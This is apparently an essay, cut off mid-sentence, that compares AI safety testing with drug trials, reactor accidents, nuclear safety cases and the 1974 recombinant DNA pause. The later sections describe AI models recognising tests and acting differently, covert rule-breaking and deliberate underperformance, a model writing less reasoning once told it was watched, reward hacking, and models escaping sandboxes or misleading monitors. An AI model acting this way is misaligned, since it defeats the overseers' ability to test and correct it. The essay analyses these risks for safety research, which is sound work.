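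Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more data. As Global Health NOW recounts, the company withdrew its application after the birth defects became known in late 1961. Even so, about 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide in an unregulated trial. Companies could then send a new drug to doctors and invite them to try it. Officials linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the country.

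Until October 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing an application if the FDA did not object. That month, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove before sale that a drug was effective as well as safe. The evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The FDA's history of clinical trials treats this standard as the basis of drug approval since then. The amendments also required researchers to obtain informed consent from the people they tested and companies to report serious side effects after approval, and they gave the FDA 180 days to decide instead of 60.

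The law's best-known requirement, proof of effectiveness, did not address what had gone wrong. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had delayed its approval under the older safety rules. Tighter control of experimental drugs and compulsory reporting of side effects addressed the problem more directly. Even a large trial might have missed the danger, and a trial in 3,000 men would have missed it, because the drug damages an embryo only during a few weeks of early pregnancy.

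The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that patients followed strict rules on pregnancy tests and contraception. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which the drug harms embryos until 2010. Doctors could use it safely before then because they knew whom it harmed and when.

### How trials do the work of a mechanism

Today a company usually tests a drug in animals first and then in people, in stages. Each stage exposes more people, and starts only after the previous one has gone well. Phase 1 involves perhaps 20 to 100 people and mainly tests safety and dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 often involves 300 to 3,000, whom researchers assign at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, so a clear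 difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug.

Drug trial results carry over reasonably well to later patients, even when nobody knows how the drug works. Some critics of AI testing argue the opposite about tests in general, that a good result carries over to real use only if people know why the product passed. Drug results carry over because the patients in the trial resemble later patients and every tablet contains the same compound. When either condition fails, the results become unreliable. A trial of thalidomide in men, for example, would not have shown that it causes birth defects when taken during pregnancy.

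Surveillance after approval is meant to detect harms too rare for trials to reveal. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a blockage of the bowel, compared with 1 of about 4,600 others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage, and health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. Later studies put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each of them in more than 60,000 infants.

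### The rule of three

The size of these trials follows from a simple piece of statistics. Suppose that a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that n independent trials produce no failures. The probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

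When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a certain harm, the upper bound on the risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Bainbridge and colleagues used the rule to set a minimum of 3,000 patients for studies in their review. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, researchers would need 30 million patients with no case of the harm.

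The table applies the rule to an AI service that handles a billion requests a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The last column gives the highest plausible number of failures given the test results, and the true number may be far lower. But even a failure rate of 1 in a million, which would be excellent for a medicine, means 1,000 failures a day at this scale. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage each failure could do, which is little for a wrong film date but potentially a great deal for usable instructions for a weapon.

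Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the benefit. At 34 deaths per million, 300 million anaesthetics a year would cause about 10,000 deaths. People accept this because surgery without anaesthesia would be much worse.

AI developers can run far more trials than drug companies can. Thirty million requests is about 43 minutes of traffic for the service in the table. Judging whether each answer was a failure is harder. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 250 working years, so developers have to automate most of the checking. If the automated checker misses half the failures, the bound doubles. The trials must also be independent. A tester learns little more from ten thousand rewordings of the same question than from the first few.

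### London's argument for accuracy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that in medicine, being able to produce good results and verify them can matter more than being able to explain them. London was responding to writers who said doctors should not rely on a system that cannot give reasons for its decisions. London replied that opaque decisions are already common in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Medical theories are also often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be a poor guide to what will help a patient.

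Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient is at risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Patients had already died because doctors prescribed the drugs on the basis of a plausible theory before anyone had run the trial.

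The usual counter-example to London's argument comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), which describes a system that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The records were accurate, but these patients died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the error because they could read the system's rules. Testing its accuracy on similar records would not have revealed it.

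London discussed this case and proposed restricting each system to the task it has been validated for. Predicting who will die under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. This reply is sound, but it makes the argument narrower than its slogan suggests. Developers have to test the actual use, in the place where doctors will use the system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a commercial warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. They found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and that its overall accuracy was well below the developer's figures.

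Good trials of medical AI exist. In Sweden, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A hospital can reasonably act on that result without knowing how the software recognises a tumour. The trial had one task, a known population and an outcome that doctors could confirm with a biopsy. A general-purpose AI model has none of these, so London's argument does not justify releasing one based on its test scores.

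### Licensing AI like a medicine

Several writers have proposed that governments approve AI much as the FDA approves drugs. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposes a federal agency to review the most complex and dangerous algorithms before sale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended a similar safety review to a US Senate committee in May 2023. In *Safe before Sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop set out what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The model's main attraction is that a drug company has to show that its product is safe enough, while in most other industries the authorities have to show that a product is dangerous.

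In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, doubted that the agency's approach would work for AI if governments simply copied it. A drug is a specific compound that a company proposes to sell at a stated dose for a stated disease. The regulated product is much harder to define when customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools. Regulators also don't know in advance which harms to test for, and a harm may spread to people who never used the product.

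Other critics worry that regulation delays useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the American market by more than half, and concluded that it cost patients more than it saved them. Some of the fall probably had other causes, and some of the missing drugs would not have worked. Still, going without a useful drug harms people, even though the harm is less visible than a birth defect. An agency that held back a useful AI system would cause the same kind of less visible harm.

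Approval at the point of sale may also come too late. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. The July attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so requiring approval before sale would not have prevented it. Drug law does better here, since a company needs the FDA's permission before it can test a new drug on people. Stix and colleagues looked at the rules for drugs but gave most attention to those for pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous biological agents, because they considered these substances closer to AI in how quickly and irreversibly harm can spread.

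A licensing agency would also need good tests and access to the evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who has led AI ethics work at Twitter and in the US government, considers current testing tools scientifically inadequate, according to Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*. The newspaper's September 2026 editorial, *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*, notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack struggled to get the full data and could not query the model involved. It calls for continuous audits that companies cannot cut off and for legal deadlines for reporting incidents.

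Incident reports would be the AI equivalent of the system that detected harm from the rotavirus vaccine, but that system worked because officials also knew roughly how many infants had received the vaccine. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a comparable count of use is missing for most uses of AI. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much. Self-driving cars are an exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Companies that run AI services could supply at least part of the missing count, since they can count the requests they handle.

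### Products that recognise a test

Researchers often conceal from patients whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, because expectations affect how people feel. The drug itself cannot detect that it is being tested, but some manufactured products can. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to run their full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

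Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The experiment did not show that models behaved differently when they recognised a test.

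OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, investigated that question in a September 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about principles against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then tried the models in more than 180 simulated situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

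The researchers could not rule out that awareness of testing explained part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement. The models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers edited this text to treat the situation as a test and let the model continue from there, covert actions became rarer. When they edited it to treat the situation as real, covert actions became more common. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, but it comes from artificial situations and models that are now old.

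Newer models may be harder to test. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time GPT-6 Astra could detect that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less of its reasoning there. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Her account is second-hand, and she is arguing for slower development, so readers should treat the figure of one half with some caution.

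The rule of three shows how much such awareness would weaken the evidence from trials. Suppose that a model recognises half of its tests and behaves well whenever it does. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 1,500 then give evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Running twice as many trials would make up for this if the model recognised a random half of them, but it probably doesn't. A scene in which it finds an unguarded password and has a motive to use it looks more contrived than a request for a recipe. The most important trials may therefore be the least informative, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

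Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or replay requests from real users with the personal details removed. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, as interpretability researchers have begun to do. Monitoring after release, like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, doesn't require a convincing imitation of real use, but some of the evidence arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk.

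### Products that change after the trial

People who rely on a trial also assume that the product in use is still the one researchers tested. Aspirin is the same compound today as it was in 1899, so evidence about it has accumulated for more than a century. AI companies replace or update their models every few months, sometimes without renaming them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The June version was not worse at everything, but anyone who relied on the March results for this task would have greatly overestimated it.

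Strictly, each update resets n in the rule of three to zero. In practice a new version usually has much in common with the old one, so earlier results are still some evidence of its safety, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much. A small change in training can have wide effects, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o more flattering.

The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that use AI. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe which changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits software that reads one type of scan, because the manufacturer can run the same accuracy test after every update. The developer of a general-purpose model would first have to decide which of the model's thousands of uses to test again.

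## Nuclear reactors: accidents despite known physics

Anaesthetists made their work much safer without understanding how their drugs acted. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, could calculate by the 1970s how a chain reaction grows and how much water it takes to cool the fuel, but they still lost reactors at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which gives off heat and two or three more neutrons. The power holds steady when, on average, exactly one of these splits another nucleus. Operators adjust that average with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Inserting all the rods normally stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power. At Three Mile Island this was about 160 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if the cooling water drained away.

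### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

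A light in the control room showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open. When the light went out, the operators mistakenly concluded that the valve had closed. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve might have alerted them to the leak, but a valve there had been leaking slightly before the accident, so they were used to high temperature readings.

They also misjudged the water level. The reactor had no water gauge, so they relied on one in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. A high level there usually means the system has plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge rose even though the reactor was losing water.

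The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So when the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut back the flow. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. At 6:22 a.m. the staff closed a second valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak, but the fuel was already badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

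The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The leak did no damage because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators found the leak in about 20 minutes. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel, and he proposed new instructions for operators. The company had not sent out those instructions by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators there knew how a reactor works, but nobody had told them how theirs would behave with this kind of leak.

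### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used water to carry heat away and graphite to slow the neutrons down, since slow neutrons split uranium more readily. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it turned to steam it absorbed fewer, so the chain reaction sped up and made more steam. At high power the hotter fuel kept this in check by capturing more neutrons without splitting. Below about a fifth of full power the steam effect was stronger, and a rise in power tended to cause a further rise. Most Western reactors use the water itself to slow the neutrons, so their chain reaction dies down if the water boils away.

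On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were preparing to test whether the slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat. As the operators reduced the power, it dropped to about 30 megawatts, and neutron-absorbing products of the reaction built up in the fuel. The operators had to pull out nearly all the control rods to bring the power back to even 200 megawatts.

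Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully out, the graphite hung in the middle of the reactor with more than a metre of water beneath it. When the rod went back in, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so for the first few seconds the rod strengthened the chain reaction at the bottom of the reactor. This hardly mattered while many rods were partly in, but when nearly all of them were out, inserting them together would produce the effect in all of them at once.

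At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the control rods into the reactor. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. Investigators think the rods probably started the surge or made it much worse. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness in the following months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, though other estimates differ widely.

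The reactor's designers knew about the flaw. Physicists had measured it in 1983 while starting up an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and the design institute told other plants that it planned to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. It never imposed the limit. The operating rules at Chernobyl required a reserve equal to at least 15 rods in the reactor, and the operators had about eight. But the rules described the reserve mainly as a way to spread the power evenly, and did not warn that without it the shutdown button could cause an explosion. The control desk also had no gauge showing the reserve.

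The first international report, written in 1986 by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on the Soviet account and put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the same group gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to tell the operators about it. The operators did take risks, including running the test at far too low a power, but they could not take the danger in the design into account because they did not know about it.

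Understanding the physics was still useful. Experts on boilers argued about explosions for decades, whereas physicists could reconstruct both nuclear accidents in detail. The physics helped Soviet engineers, who soon changed the rods and fuel in the remaining RBMKs, and none of those reactors has had a comparable accident. The operators had needed far less information before the accident, but it had not reached them.

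### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had advised the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, doubted that better communication would be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have accidents because of how they are built, no matter how careful the people in charge are.

Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see, such as a leak that makes a water gauge rise. Coupling is tight when one event follows another so quickly that people have no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can fix a muddled timetable before it does harm, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A reactor is both complex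 and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that small faults in it would sometimes combine into a disaster before anyone understood them. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. In 1966 a piece of metal came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, melting some of the fuel. Engineers had added the metal late in the design as a safety measure. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and restrict some other technologies, including recombinant DNA research.

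A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with few accidents, namely aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant in California. During busy periods on the carriers, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, even if that person was junior. Several people watched each landing, and commanders praised sailors who reported their own mistakes. The researchers thought such habits could make up for complexity and tight coupling.

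The American nuclear industry adopted some of these habits after 1979. It set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and circulate reports of incidents like the one at Davis-Besse, and unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies could learn a lot from the industry.

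Both theories are hard to test. Perrow's supporters can say that a reactor that has run for 30 years without an accident just hasn't had its accident yet, while the Berkeley group's supporters can blame any meltdown on operators who were not reliable enough. Scott Sagan tried to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He had expected more support for the Berkeley group's theory, but found more for Perrow's. But the sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, came after clear warnings that managers had failed to pass on. Hopkins seems right about this accident, which means the case for giving up reactors was weaker than Perrow thought.

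The theory is more useful as advice on design. An AI agent inside a company may be able to call other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start new training runs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that no single check on inputs or outputs can capture the combined risk. These are complex interactions in Perrow's sense, but the developer can partly choose how tightly the systems are coupled. It can require a person's approval before a training run starts, which slows the work but gives people time to think.

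### Putting numbers on an accident

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely such chains of events are. They list the ways each part can fail and estimate how often each failure happens, mostly from operating records. They combine these figures in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and branches down to the failures that could cause it. If the accident requires two independent failures, engineers multiply their probabilities. If either failure would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when both are small.

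Suppose that a plant has two barriers against a release of radioactive gas, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. But the same flood may disable both barriers, or the same technician may fit both with the wrong part. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of each barrier's failures has a cause that also disables the other. With a failure probability p for each barrier, the probability that both fail is roughly

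βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If β is 5%, this comes to 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million, so common causes make the accident about 50 times as likely.

| Failures of each barrier | Share with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5 |

Making each of the two barriers ten times as reliable would make it a hundred times rarer for both to fail independently, but here it makes joint failures of all kinds only about ten times rarer. A third barrier of the same kind would hardly help if the same flood disabled it too. Engineers therefore try to use different kinds of equipment in different places. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators able to supply power.

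A mistaken belief can also be a common cause of several errors. At Three Mile Island the operators failed to close the second valve and also cut back the emergency water. An analyst who gave each mistake a 1 in 100 chance and treated them as independent would have put the chance of both at 1 in 10,000. But the operators made both mistakes because they didn't know that water was escaping, so the true figure would have been much closer to 1 in 100.

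The method's record is mixed. The first full study of this kind, led by the physicist Norman Rasmussen for the US government, estimated in 1975 that fuel would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review criticised the study for understating its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island supported one of the study's main findings, that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the large pipe bursts regulators had focused on.

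By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate implies fewer than one meltdown in that time, but at least five reactors had melted down, three of them at Fukushima. This isn't a strict test, because he had studied only two American designs. Still, the experience suggests the method is better at ranking dangers than at estimating total risk.

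Common causes matter just as much for AI. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Stix and colleagues also recommend stacking imperfect protections, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such layers, including monitoring and sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. A model more capable than its developers realise could both escape from a sandbox and mislead the monitor. Nobody has published a good estimate of β for these layers.

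### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, who compared boilers with software in 1992, raises a more basic objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that fault trees and standard risk assessment assume accidents happen because components fail. But software usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Such an event doesn't fit naturally into a fault tree, because no component has failed.

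Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The liquid reacted with the catalyst pellets inside, which everyone had believed was impossible, and gas began to build up. When the liquid level in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The operators, who had no training in start-up and could not see how fast the temperature was rising, added more heat. The pressure then rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

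According to Leveson, no safety device failed before the final burst. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants. An engineer with perfect figures for how often the valves stuck could still have missed the danger.

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts using her method identify which actions by a person or program could be dangerous, in which circumstances, and what wrong belief could lead to them. She cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where an expert team had used HAZOP, an established method for examining possible deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A smaller team using Leveson's method, without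 knowing about the fire, found the flaw in less than half the time.

Leveson is promoting her own method, and a single plant is weak evidence. She partly acknowledges this when she says that scientific comparisons in this industry are only beginning. HAZOP also differs from a fault tree. But her criticism does not depend on whether her alternative is better. AI developers already see something similar in reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score in training. Every component works, and the model does what the scoring rule rewards, but not what its developers wanted.

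### Safety cases for reactors

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, a nuclear site licence holder must produce one and keep it up to date. The licence holder also needs the regulator's permission for important steps such as starting up a new reactor. The regulator's staff examine the argument and can refuse permission.

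For instance, a company may claim that the reactor will shut down safely if its main pumps stop. It argues that either of two different systems can stop the chain reaction, and supports this with test records and calculations of how hot the fuel would get. The safety case also includes limits on operation, such as the minimum number of working pumps, and the reason for each. Chernobyl's operators had such a limit, the reserve of 15 rods, but were not told the reason for it.

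British regulators judge nuclear safety partly by risk assessment. They aim to keep the yearly risk of being killed by an accident at a nuclear site below 1 in a million for any person living nearby, but they do not expect a failure rate for everything. At the Sizewell B plant, it was hard to show how reliable the computerised shutdown system was, so the company also installed a second system that uses simpler hardware and no software.

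A safety case can fail if its writers already know what conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. According to Leveson, the official inquiry found that the people responsible for checking the aircraft had concentrated on showing it was safe rather than looking for dangerous features of its design.

### Safety cases for AI

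AI researchers began adapting this method in about 2024. Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments that year and said that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cautioned that the method was at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance about future systems with more dangerous capabilities. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still describe the debate as "nascent".

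*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines what a full safety argument might contain. It considers an AI agent that does research at an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The case rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. Engineers can measure how often a type of valve sticks by testing a thousand of them, but no comparable test yet exists for the claim that an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.

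In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea during training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover use of the finished model. By November, after pausing some training, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage.

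The review process deals with part of the Nimrod problem. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, someone from outside the training team must look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

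These are sensible rules, but the people with the veto all work for the company that wants to train the model, whereas a reactor's owner has to persuade an outside regulator. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time, but governments cannot reliably find out which AI systems a company uses internally. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules on AI, including the lack of any requirement for safety evidence before release.

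OpenAI's leaders have since suggested going further. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before any model passes a set level of capability. The proposal does not settle who would enforce this.

An outside regulator would still have to judge the argument, and AI lacks much of what makes a reactor's safety case checkable. A nuclear engineer starts with a list of valves, pumps and pipes. A valve can stick open or closed, and records from many similar valves show how often each happens. A single weight in a neural network has no function of its own that could fail in this way, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can misbehave. Failure rates from tests are hard to apply to a new version or a new use, and testing alone cannot establish that a very rare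 disaster is rare enough.

The equipment around a model is more familiar to engineers, who can measure how often an alarm goes unanswered or a network filter lets through traffic it should block. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. Nuclear practice therefore applies more to an argument that relies on containing a model than to one that relies on the model's honesty.

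Unlike a reactor valve, an AI agent may search for ways to defeat a safeguard such as its sandbox, so the sandbox's failure rate depends on the agent inside it. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Their attempts are good evidence about those models, but a more capable model may find a route they missed.

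## Pausing for knowledge: recombinant DNA in 1974 and AI in 2026

A developer who cannot tell whether a safeguard will hold can also stop work until someone finds out. Biologists did this in 1974 with recombinant DNA, a technique that had not harmed anyone. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work for similar reasons.

### Joining DNA from different species

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have assembled from more than one source. By 1973 they could make it fairly easily with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave short loose ends, so two pieces cut by the same enzyme fit together even if they came from different species. A researcher could join a piece of foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium then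 copied the foreign DNA every time it divided.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues used this method to give *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, and the gene worked. Researchers soon put frog and fruit fly DNA into the bacteria too.

The worry had started earlier, with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. His laboratory was joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack warned him that laboratory workers might be at risk if tumour genes got into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes Berg's memory of a 1971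 summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people drank beer until midnight and argued about the hazards.

Biologists knew a great deal about the parts they were combining. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* suggests that *E. coli* was the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But nobody could predict how the bacterium would behave with genes from a tumour virus inside it, because nobody had tried the combination. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and lacked a microbiologist's safety habits.

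Some researchers thought caution would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records an objection that Francis Black of Yale raised at a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973. He argued that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, and that scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

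### The letter of July 1974

Later that year, scientists at another conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and the academy turned to Berg. He and ten colleagues published their answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

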